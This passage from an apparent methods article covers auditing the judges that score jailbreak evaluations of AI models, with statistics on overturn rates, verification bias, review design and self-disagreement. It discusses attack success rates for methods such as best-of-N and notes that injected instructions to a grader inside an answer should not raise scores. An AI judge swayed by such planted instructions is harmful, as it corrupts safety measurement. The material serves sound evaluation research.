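A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers did this because most attacks fail, and annotators would otherwise have spent nearly all their time confirming refusals.

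The annotators rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and a labelling company did the other 4,272. When the researchers checked 90 of the company's labels, they agreed on whether the response was harmful in 95% of cases. The standard was fairly lenient towards the first judge, because annotators rated whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

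The figures needed to calculate the overturn rate are inconsistent. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. But 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. Annotators overturned 78% of StrongREJECT's harmful verdicts if the counts are right, or 22% if the percentages are right.

The paper also says that the number of responses falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5, which supports the higher figure. If so, the three harmful ratings can't make up more than 60% of the total, which rules out 78% harmful. But the paper also calls the two groups "relatively balanced", which fits neither reading. An overturn rate of about 78% is more likely, and counting the labels, which the researchers have released, would settle the question.

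StrongREJECT could have 78% of its flags overturned and still be right about most responses. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 14 are harmful. A judge that catches all 14 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones will flag 64 responses in total. Annotators will overturn 50 of those flags, or 78%, even though the judge is right about 99.5% of all the responses. Best-of-N produces very large numbers of mostly harmless responses, so even a low false-positive rate can make most of the flags wrong.

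#### How the other judges did

For the audit's best-known result, the researchers ran four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. The judges averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both), where guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% on another's. A different threshold would not have helped much. The researchers estimated how often one judge, JailJudge, would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, this rate ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

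The paper's result applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so its conclusion that judges are barely better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations is too broad. This filtering removed the obvious refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The same HarmBench classifier did far better on the 596 responses described in the first section.

The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the audit and the data developers usually use to validate judges. Attacks distort a model's writing, models differ in style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. These explanations are plausible, and the scores did vary with all three factors. Selection probably also accounts for part of the gap. Every harmless response in the audit had already been misclassified by one judge, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the audit, three of the four judges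 were each right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% on the whole balanced sample. Without labels for unflagged responses, nobody can tell how much of the poor performance comes from the attacks and how much from the filter.

The result still matters because flagged responses determine an attack success rate. A judge that can't sort them produces a bad score, however well it recognises refusals.

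#### The effect on attack success rates

The researchers estimated that effect by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Several rates fell sharply, and in the paper's main example, best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts per request, so it is especially vulnerable to the build-up of false successes described in the previous section.

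The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting an attack as successful. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that the attack worked when one response is flagged, and a 71% chance that it worked at least once when five are. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the actual chance with five flags is probably lower than 71%.

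They also released a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Scores for those requests are more reliable, but the sample is again a selected one. It excludes the other 59 requests because judges find them hard, which has no bearing on how dangerous the responses are.

### Missed harms

A review of flagged responses can find false alarms but no missed harms. Multiplying by precision has the same limit, since it can only lower an attack success rate. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 100 attacks as successful and half the flags are wrong. The corrected rate is 20%. If the judge also missed 15 successful attacks among the other 60, the true rate is 35%, and no amount of further checking of the 40 flags would reveal it. (A later section covers corrections that deal with both kinds of error.)

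In Wan and colleagues' comparison of a classifier with a human annotator, described in the first section, the classifier flagged 33 of 1,040 responses as unsafe. If the annotator had read only those 33, they would have overturned 6, an overturn rate of 18%, and the number of unsafe responses would have fallen to 27. After reading all 1,040, the annotator counted 48. If the annotator was right, reviewing only the flagged responses would have moved the count further from the truth.

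It also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can reduce the overturn rate by making the judge flag less. A judge that flags only the most blatant response in an evaluation will probably have an overturn rate of 0%, but it will miss nearly everything it should flag.

Appeals can also be one-sided in the opposite direction. In the prize competition from the first section, attackers had no reason to appeal a verdict of success, so appeals could correct missed harms but few false alarms. Baseball mostly doesn't have this problem, because every call goes against one team.

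### Verification bias and the Begg-Greenes correction

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. Doctors often check a screening result with a biopsy or another invasive test, and they are much more likely to order one for a patient who screened positive. A study that includes only patients whose results were checked will therefore contain too few of the people whose disease the screening missed, and the screening test will look more sensitive than it is.

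The same thing happens when reviewers check all of a judge's unsafe verdicts but only some of its safe ones. Suppose a judge marks 100 responses unsafe and 900 safe. Reviewers, whose labels we assume are correct, check all 100 unsafe verdicts and a random 90 of the safe ones.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Reviewed | Truly unsafe among reviewed | Estimate for all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
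| Unsafe | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Safe | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

The judge caught 70 of the 73 unsafe responses among the 190 reviewed, an apparent sensitivity of 96%. But the reviewers saw only a tenth of the responses the judge labeled safe, so the three misses they found represent about 30 overall. The judge therefore caught about 70 of 100 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 70%. The reviewed sample also understates specificity. The judge correctly labeled 87 of the 117 safe responses in the sample, or 74%, but about 870 of 900 overall, or 97%.

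Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction for diagnostic tests in 1983. It uses the reviewed items to estimate how often each verdict is wrong, then applies those estimates to all the items that received the verdict:

sensitivity = (*U* × *p*) ÷ (*U* × *p* + *S* × *q*)

*U* and *S* are the total numbers of unsafe and safe verdicts, *p* is the share of reviewed unsafe verdicts that were truly unsafe, and *q* is the share of reviewed safe verdicts that were truly unsafe. In the example, the formula gives (100 × 0.70) ÷ (100 × 0.70 + 900 × 0.033), or 70%.

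The corrected figure can be very imprecise because it depends heavily on a few missed harms in the sample. If 3 of 90 sampled safe verdicts are misses, the Wilson interval for that proportion is about 1.1% to 9.3%. Across 900 safe verdicts, that means 10 to 84 missed harms, and a sensitivity between 45% and 87%.

More seriously, the correction assumes that whether an item was chosen for review depended only on the judge's verdict, not on whether that verdict was right. Random sampling within each verdict guarantees this, but appeals violate it because people appeal wrong decisions more often. In the appeal example at the start of this section, applying the 51% overturn rate to all 1,000 decisions would give an estimate of about 513 errors, when the grader made 50.

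Evaluators can relax the assumption a little by splitting the items further, for example by type of attack or by the judge's confidence, and correcting within each group. This works if reviewers chose cases using features that the evaluators recorded, but not if they chose them because something in the text looked wrong. Evaluators cannot make the correction at all when people review only unsafe verdicts, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because they have no data for estimating *q*.

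### Sending only disagreements to a third grader

Another common way to save effort is to compare a judge's verdicts with a human's, accept every verdict on which they agree, and send only the disagreements, where the known problems are, to a third grader. In the 1990s, researchers evaluating new tests for infections such as chlamydia did much the same thing under the name discrepant analysis, and statisticians showed that it makes the new test look better than it is.

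Before the third grader reviews the disagreements, each one counts as an error by the judge. The third grader can change some of those errors to correct verdicts, but never reviews the agreements, so verdicts already counted as correct stay that way. Review can therefore raise the judge's apparent accuracy but can't lower it.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 100 are unsafe. The judge and the human each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent.

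| | Both say unsafe | Only the judge says unsafe | Only the human says unsafe | Both say safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe (100) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Truly safe (900) | 9 | 81 | 81 | 729 |

They disagree on 194 responses, and a perfect third grader sides with the judge on 97 of them. Adding the 806 agreements gives the judge an apparent accuracy of 90.3%. Its true accuracy is 89%, because both graders got 13 of the agreed responses wrong. A third grader who tossed a coin would also side with the judge about 97 times, giving the same apparent accuracy on average. A high score after such a review is therefore weak evidence that anyone has judged the disputed responses well.

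The inflation in this example is small because the errors are independent. It grows quickly if the two graders tend to make the same mistakes, as two model judges might. Suppose both still have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but they jointly miss 15 unsafe responses and jointly flag 60 safe ones. They then disagree on only 70 responses. After a third, error-free grader settles those, the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%.

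Published evaluations use this design. The blind review by Timm and colleagues covered only the responses on which automated evaluators and human labellers differed, and left the other 516 labels unchanged. Because the reviewers saw only disagreements, any label they changed could only move closer to the evaluators' verdict, and blinding could not prevent this. The resulting fall in apparent missed jailbreaks may well reflect real mistakes by the labellers. The result would have been more convincing if the reviewers had also regraded a random sample of the 516, because any jailbreaks that both the evaluators and the labellers missed would be among them.

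## Designing the second review

Evaluators can avoid most of the selection problems in the previous section by choosing the items for review at random. They also have to decide who reviews, what the reviewers see, how many people review each item, and how to combine their opinions into one verdict. Each of these decisions can change the overturn rate even when the first grader's verdicts stay the same.

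### Which items to review

In a random audit, every response has the same chance of review, so the overturn rate in the sample estimates the rate for the whole evaluation without adjustment. The drawback is that reviewers spend most of their time confirming obvious verdicts if the first grader is usually right.

In a stratified audit, evaluators divide the responses into groups and draw a random sample from each. They can review a larger share of the doubtful responses, provided they weight the results afterwards, as in the Begg-Greenes correction.

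Suppose several model judges grade 10,000 responses. They are unanimous on 9,000 and split on 1,000. Reviewers check 100 of the unanimous verdicts and 200 of the split ones.

| First judges | Responses | Share of all responses (*W*) | Reviewed (*n*) | Overturned | Overturn rate (*p*) | Expected overturns in a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 9,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 450 |
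| Split | 1,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 400 |

The reviewers overturned 85 of 300 verdicts, a raw rate of 28%. But two-thirds of the sample came from the split verdicts, which make up only a tenth of the evaluation. The weighted rate gives each group its true share:

weighted rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 8.5%

More than half of the expected overturns are among the unanimous verdicts, even though only a small share of those verdicts are wrong. A review of only the split verdicts would have missed all 450 of these overturns.

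The uncertainty also needs weighting:

variance = *W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂

In the example, the unanimous group contributes 0.000385 to the variance and the split group 0.000012. The square root of the total is about 2 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either side of 8.5%. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals is safer because the unanimous sample has only five overturns, and it gives a range of about 6% to 14%.

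#### Choosing a sample size

Nearly all the variance (97%) in the overall rate comes from the unanimous group, so the reviewers in this example should have sampled more of that group if they only wanted the overall rate. Even a simple random sample of 300 responses would have had a margin of error of 3.2 points instead of 3.9. Reviewing extra split verdicts did give them a better estimate for that group, 40% plus or minus 7 points, which helps someone decide whether to send every split verdict to a person.

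For the most precise overall rate, each group's sample should be proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). That means 240 unanimous verdicts and 60 split ones, for a margin of 2.8 points. With this allocation, the total number of reviews needed is

*n* = (1.96 ÷ margin)² × (*W*₁√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + *W*₂√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))²

A margin of 2 points would take about 580 reviews, and a margin of 1 point would take four times as many. Evaluators don't know the overturn rates before the audit, so they have to guess them or run a small pilot. Guessing too close to 50% is safer than guessing too close to zero, because it makes the sample larger than necessary instead of too small.

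#### An audit of 618 responses

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether different safeguards around a model fail on the same harmful requests. A model judge graded each response five times, and the majority verdict counted. If the judge refused to grade a response, a second model judge from another developer graded it.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 responses, seeing only the request and the response. The sample covered the responses on which the five verdicts split, those the judge refused to grade, and 80 randomly chosen responses with unanimous verdicts, half of them marked harmful.

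| Stratum | Reviewed | Annotator agreed | Annotator disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five verdicts split | 341 | 192 (56%) | 149 (44%) |
| First judge refused to grade | 197 | 151 (77%) | 46 (23%) |
| Five verdicts unanimous | 80 | 63 (79%) | 17 (21%) |

On the split responses, the annotator agreed with the majority verdict no more often than chance. Across the whole sample, the annotator disagreed with 34% of the verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that their figures describe the sample and not the full set of responses, because they deliberately included so many hard cases.

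They also recalculated their results with the annotator's labels, which covered 584 of the 2,400 test results in the main comparison. The new labels changed 153 results from safe to harmful and 60 from harmful to safe. The measured success rate of attacks rose by between 0 and 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. This did not change the study's main conclusion that no two safeguards demonstrably shared weaknesses beyond what repeated tests of the unprotected model would produce. Five pairs of safeguards had been slightly above that benchmark with the judge's labels, but none were with the annotator's.

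This is good evidence that the doubtful labels did not produce the conclusion, but weaker evidence about the other 1,816 results, which kept their original labels. The annotator disagreed with 21% of the unanimous verdicts in the sample. Even half that rate among the 1,816 would mean nearly 200 more changes, almost as many as the relabelling made. A larger sample of unanimous verdicts would have helped to estimate how many of those labels would change.

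### Who reviews

An overturn rate depends on the reviewers' standards as well as the first grader's mistakes. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) had examiners at different levels re-mark the same 200 English exam scripts without seeing the original marks. The original marks averaged 22.1 out of 40, compared with 21.5 from assistant examiners and 25.3 from senior examiners. The original marking would therefore look much too harsh if senior examiners had the final say, but slightly generous if assistant examiners did.

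Seniority didn't reliably bring reviewers closer to the first marker either. In English, the seniors' marks were further from the original marks than the assistants' were, but in Classical Greek they were slightly closer. Evaluators should therefore use several reviewers, assign items to them at random and publish an overturn rate for each. If one reviewer overturns 30% of verdicts and another 10% on similar items, the difference comes from the reviewers.

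Reviewers should also have no stake in the result. The annotator in the 618-response audit was an author of the study, so it was especially important to hide the judge's verdicts and the names of the safeguards. Model reviewers also need to be checked for independence, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the first judge will uphold them.

An evaluator can test reviewers with seeded cases, which are items with known answers, by mixing them into the reviewers' ordinary work without identifying them. *Quantifying marker agreement* (2007) describes this practice in on-screen exam marking. It calls the result accuracy instead of agreement because the seeded scripts have a correct mark.

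*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, recommends similar tests before a model judge grades real work. An empty answer should score near zero, a model solution should score high, and instructions to the grader inside an answer should not raise its score.

If reviewers can see the first verdict, some seeded cases should come with a wrong one. The share of these wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn shows how well they catch mistakes, and the share of correct verdicts they overturn shows how often they introduce new ones. Even a reviewer who gets 30 of 30 seeded cases right could have an error rate of up to 11%, by the Wilson interval. Because experts had to agree on the correct verdicts for seeded cases, these cases tend to be clear, and reviewers will probably do worse on ordinary items. Seeded cases should be excluded from the overturn rate.

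### What reviewers see

In a sighted review, unlike a blind one, the reviewer sees the first verdict, often along with the first grader's reasons. The best evidence on the difference comes from school exams. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, summarises five earlier studies, all suggesting that second markers agree more with the original marks when they can see them. In one from 1979, senior examiners' marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.7 when they could see the original marks and 5.5 when they couldn't.

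An overturn rate can depend heavily on whether the second review is sighted or blind. When senior examiners re-marked the Classical Greek scripts in Vidal Rodeiro's experiment, they gave exactly the original mark to 50% of scripts in the sighted condition and 17% in the blind one. If every changed mark counts as an overturn, the same original marking has an overturn rate of 50% under sighted review and 83% under blind review. None of the sighted re-marks differed from the original by more than six marks out of 60, while 4% of the blind re-marks, including those by assistants, did.

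This may be because the examiners moved towards the number they saw, or because the first marker's comments pointed out things they would otherwise have missed. The sighted review hides errors in the first case and prevents them in the second. Measuring agreement can't distinguish the two, because both raise it.

#### Which is more accurate?

Ofqual tried to answer this with an experiment of its own. Thirty-two examiners re-marked scripts from candidates who had challenged their results, using four procedures:

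- a sighted review
- a sighted review that ignored small changes, for example of up to three marks
- a blind re-mark by one examiner
- blind re-marks by two examiners, who then agreed on a joint mark where they differed

Since nobody knew the correct marks, Ofqual estimated them by averaging many independent blind marks. Review by two blind examiners came closest to the estimate. The ordinary sighted review was second, with about 5% to 6% fewer scripts close to the estimate. It beat the single blind re-mark, even though the estimate was built from single blind marks, which should have given that procedure an advantage. Ofqual's explanation is that a lone blind examiner avoids the influence of the first mark but may introduce a new error by misreading or overlooking something. Ignoring small changes made the marks less accurate.

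Reviewers don't always follow a verdict they can see. F1000's *Open to influence* studied peer reviewers at a publisher where later reviewers can read earlier reports. Later reviewers agreed with earlier ones no more than reviewers whose reports appeared at the same time agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.28. But F1000 compared existing reports and did not randomly assign reviewers to see earlier ones. Peer reviewers also write their own assessment, which may make them less likely to defer than an examiner checking someone else's mark.

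Whether the second review should be blind or sighted depends on its purpose. An evaluator who wants to measure how often the first grader is wrong needs a blind review, because a sighted one may make the grader look more reliable than it is. An evaluator who mainly wants good final verdicts, and has only one reviewer per item, may do better with a sighted review. Evaluators can get both by asking reviewers to record a blind verdict, then showing them the first grader's verdict and reasons and letting them revise. Nagl recommends that examiners form a view before they see a model's grade, and that evaluators validate model judges against blind human grades.

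#### Models that reconsider

A related design is to tell the first judge that someone disagrees and ask it to reconsider. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how well language models do this. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage that contained the evidence. After a model answered, they asked it to decide again under three conditions. In one, it simply reconsidered. In the other two, it also saw the opposite answer, without reasons, from another assistant that the prompt described as either anonymous or a specialist in the field.

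All five models became less accurate after the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the anonymous assistant did. Across the five models, 1,322 of 1,887 changed answers (70%) went from right to wrong.

The models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but not by enough. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and *h* the share of right answers that it changes. Then

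change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

so reconsidering helps only if *b* ÷ *h* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). When 90% of the first answers are right, a model must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

The same condition applies to any second review of safe-or-unsafe verdicts. If a grader is right about 950 of 1,000 responses, the ratio must be above 19. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the wrong verdicts but changes 5% of the right ones has a ratio of only 16. That reviewer would fix 40 mistakes and make about 48 new ones.

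When Tang and Lin gave the anonymous and specialist assistants the same short argument, the specialist label still made three models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often, and four newer models about 2 points more often on average. The newer models varied widely in a smaller test with no arguments. GPT-5.6 lost 8.8 points of accuracy after the specialist disagreed, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and was the only model whose accuracy did not fall.

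When three models were told to change their answers only if the passage supported the change, harmful changes fell from 171 to 76. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument. Evaluators who ask a judge to reconsider should therefore keep its original verdict and use cases with known answers to test whether the revised verdicts are better.

### How many reviewers per item

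Under a fixed budget, more reviewers per item means fewer items. For estimating an average overturn rate, it is usually better to review more items. Verdicts vary partly because some items are harder than others and partly because reviewers disagree about the same item. If *N* items each receive *K* independent reviews, then

variance = item variance ÷ *N* + reviewer variance ÷ (*N* × *K*)

A second review of the same item reduces only the part of the variance that comes from reviewers, while reviewing a new item also reduces the part that comes from items. Suppose the budget covers 600 reviews, the overturn rate is 20%, and items and reviewers each account for half the variance. Reviewing 600 items once each gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for reviewing 200 items three times each.

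*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in studies that rank competing systems. Rating a full set of documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found almost the opposite. It used simulations based on seven real datasets to test how reliably an evaluation could detect a difference between two models. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item.

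Simulations at Google Research help explain the conflict. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that the best way to split ratings between more items and more raters per item depends on what evaluators measure. Comparing a model with the majority opinion generally works better with more items, while capturing the range of opinion, including how close a vote was, requires more raters per item, often more than ten. With the right split, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

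An average overturn rate is closer to the first kind of measure, so reviewing each item once is a sensible default. But if a panel of three will decide the real cases, some items need three reviews to show how often that panel would overturn a verdict. Some items also need more than one reviewer to show how much the reviewers disagree among themselves. Reviewing most items once and a random subset several times meets both needs.

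The number of different reviewers also matters. The formula above assumes that each review comes from a new reviewer, but the same few people often label everything. If one of them is unusually strict, adding items doesn't reduce the effect of that strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that evaluators need larger budgets to get significant results once they account for how individual raters behave. An audit should record who gave each rating, because public datasets often leave this out, which makes it impossible to check for the effects of individual reviewers.

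### Reaching a final verdict

When several people review an item, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their votes. A majority rule changes the first verdict if more than half of the reviewers vote to change it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as four out of five, and a consensus rule requires every reviewer's vote.

To compare the rules, suppose a first grader grades 950 of 1,000 responses correctly. Five reviewers then vote on each response, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent of each other's and of the first grader's. The first verdict stands unless enough reviewers vote against it.

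| Rule for overturning | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 50) | Right verdicts changed (of 950) | Overturn rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 190 | 23% | 80% |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 47 | 55 | 10% | 94% |
| Supermajority (4 of 5) | 37 | 6 | 4% | 98% |
| Consensus (5 of 5) | 16 | 0 | 2% | 97% |

With the same first grader and equally skilled reviewers, the overturn rate ranges from 2% to 23% depending on the review rule, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the rule. The majority rule corrects the most mistakes but slightly lowers the accuracy of the verdicts, because the panel's majority is right 94.2% of the time and the first grader 95%. The supermajority rule does best here. If the first grader were right only 70% of the time, the majority rule would do better because it would have many more mistakes to correct and fewer correct verdicts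 to wrongly overturn.

An evaluator can also set different thresholds for overturning safe and unsafe verdicts. If missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm, two votes might be enough to change a verdict from safe to unsafe, while four are needed to change it from unsafe to safe. This rule will tend to raise the number of unsafe verdicts, so the evaluator should publish it alongside the net change.

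Real panels gain less than the table suggests because their members make some of the same mistakes. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners interpreted an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority interpretation, although it was defensible. Adding those judges to the panel would make the minority interpretation look increasingly wrong without giving any new reason to reject it.

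Discussion is another way to reach a verdict, and it worked well in Ofqual's experiment, where the two blind examiners made a joint decision whenever they differed. Averaging scores can lose information, because a large gap may mean that one marker saw something the other missed. In Vidal Rodeiro's Classical Greek sample, a principal examiner settled 16 large differences between two marks, and only four of the final marks equalled the average.

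When reviewers discuss a case, they may, like the models in Tang and Lin's experiment, give way to a confident or senior colleague who is wrong. Reviewers should record their own verdicts before they talk, so that the evaluator can see how many verdicts changed and in which direction.

Some disagreements will remain, and reducing them to one verdict can be misleading. According to *Review of double marking research* (2014), exam boards that combine two examiners' marks accept that examiners can legitimately differ and that a script may not have a single true score. A safety evaluation usually needs a yes-or-no verdict for its headline score, but evaluators can still publish the vote, since a 3–2 overturn is much weaker evidence of a mistake than a 5–0 one.

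### Sending the same items to two panels

Even a well-designed panel might have decided differently with other members. Evaluators can measure how often this happens by sending some items to two independent panels. The best-known example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which did this with submitted papers in 2014 and 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two committees. Both committees judged the chosen papers independently, and 166 of these completed the process.

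| | Second committee: accept | Second committee: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee: accept | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| First committee: reject | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. (The paper's text gives 25.0%, but its counts give 25.9%.) Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on about 36%. If the second committee had been able to overrule the first, it would have overturned 49% of the acceptances and 18% of the rejections, and the number of accepted papers would have risen by one.

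NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, again with about 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again. It also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. Unsafe verdicts are often rarer than acceptances at NeurIPS, so two safety panels might agree on most responses and still disagree about many of the ones either panel calls unsafe.

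Much of the inconsistency came from individual reviewers' opinions. After adjusting for how harshly each reviewer scored, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in scores reflected views that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and this amount of subjectivity, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. In the actual experiment the figure was about 50%, but so few papers were accepted that the difference could be due to chance.

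Duplicate panels, in which a second expert panel grades the same items as the first, provide a baseline for the overturn rate. If the first panel overturns 25% of a model judge's verdicts and the second would overturn 25% of the first panel's, the judge may be no worse than another panel of experts. Without that baseline, the 25% would make the judge look unreliable. The second panel can grade a random sample of the items. With 150 responses and a disagreement rate near 25%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

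Agreement between panels would not prove that either was right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose the papers with the most references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. For outside evidence, they compared reviewers' scores with later citations. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but did correlate with them among rejected papers. They conclude that the 2014 committees were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones, which the disagreement rate alone could not have shown.

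## Measuring how often a grader disagrees with itself

Duplicate panels show how often equally qualified reviewers reach different verdicts. A simpler test, which needs only one grader, is to have that grader judge the same items twice. Most graders will change some verdicts, so some overturns would occur even if the second reviewer were an exact copy of the first.

A single grader could produce the whole 1,000-response table from the first section. Suppose it always calls 960 of the responses safe and is equally likely to call each of the other 40 safe or unsafe. If it judges every response twice, then on average it calls 10 of those 40 unsafe both times, 10 only the first time, 10 only the second time and 10 neither time, which are the counts in the table. The second pass overturns half of the first pass's unsafe verdicts, even though both apply the same standards with the same skill.

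The self-disagreement rate, which some papers call the noise floor, is the share of verdicts that change when the same grader judges the same items again. In this example it is 20 of 1,000, or 2%. With more than two runs, evaluators compare every pair of runs and average the results. For example, if a response gets an unsafe verdict in 7 of 10 runs, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree about it, a rate of 47%.

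### Repeating a human review

The main difficulty with human reviewers is that they may remember their earlier verdict if they see a response again the next day, which makes the self-disagreement rate too low. Evaluators should leave a gap between the two gradings, shuffle the items and hide the first verdicts. In *Quantitative analysis and stochastic modeling of osteophyte formation and growth process*, a study of spinal X-rays, four observers measured the same 50 images twice, two weeks apart.

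If the gap between gradings is long, the reviewer's judgment may change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled persuasion techniques in the same texts before and after a large annotation job. Each person's agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between different people was about 0.32. Some of the self-disagreement may reflect learning, since annotators can only improve by changing some of their labels.

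People can also be consistent on one part of a judgment and inconsistent on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. A safety reviewer might similarly pick out the same worrying passage both times but change their mind about whether it is bad enough to count.

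### Repeating a model judge

A model judge has no access to its past verdicts unless the software supplies them, so evaluators can rerun it immediately. The self-disagreement rate depends heavily on the settings, especially temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut self-disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

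At temperature zero a model always picks its most probable next word, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by having four judges compare pairs of chatbot answers, running each judge ten times at temperature zero without changing the model version. The judges' self-disagreement ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The likely cause is that cloud servers process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the rounding in a model's arithmetic, but Ayyagari did not test this. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again. Adding a meaningless unique string to each prompt would prevent that.

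Safety judges can disagree with themselves even at temperature zero. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran five judges three times at that setting on records of AI agents' actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself on 0.7% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on 6.8%. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the test, had a rate of 6.3%, so a more capable model wasn't necessarily more consistent.

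Most of the instability comes from a few items. In a pilot test by Ayyagari, the judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of 50 items. On the other ten, two runs on the same item disagreed about a third of the time. The average disagreement rate across all 50 items, 6.4%, therefore describes neither group well.

The rate also needs to be measured again after a model upgrade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.5 on one of Ayyagari's benchmarks (3.6% against 5.2%) but less consistent on another (14.7% against 12.2%). A repeat test should use the same model version, prompt, temperature and surrounding software as the evaluation, including the rules for reading the judge's answer and retrying failed calls. A lower temperature would probably make the verdicts look more consistent than they were in the evaluation.

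Timing matters for models too, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. Disagreement between runs on the same day mostly reflects random variation, while disagreement between runs months apart also reflects any updates. Evaluators who want to compare this year's scores with last year's should run both tests and report the difference between the two rates.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Three may be enough for an average rate, since Weng and colleagues found that going from three runs to six changed their judges' rates by at most 0.4 percentage points. But more runs help identify which individual verdicts are unstable.

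### The baseline for two graders

Self-disagreement rates can show how much two graders would disagree through random variation alone. Suppose judge A calls an item unsafe with probability *p*, and judge B calls it unsafe with probability *q*. Two runs of judge A disagree if the verdicts are unsafe then safe, or safe then unsafe, so

A's self-disagreement = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

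In the same way, B's self-disagreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of A and one run of B disagree if A's verdict is unsafe and B's is safe, or the reverse:

disagreement = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

disagreement = [2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ 2 + (*p* − *q*)²

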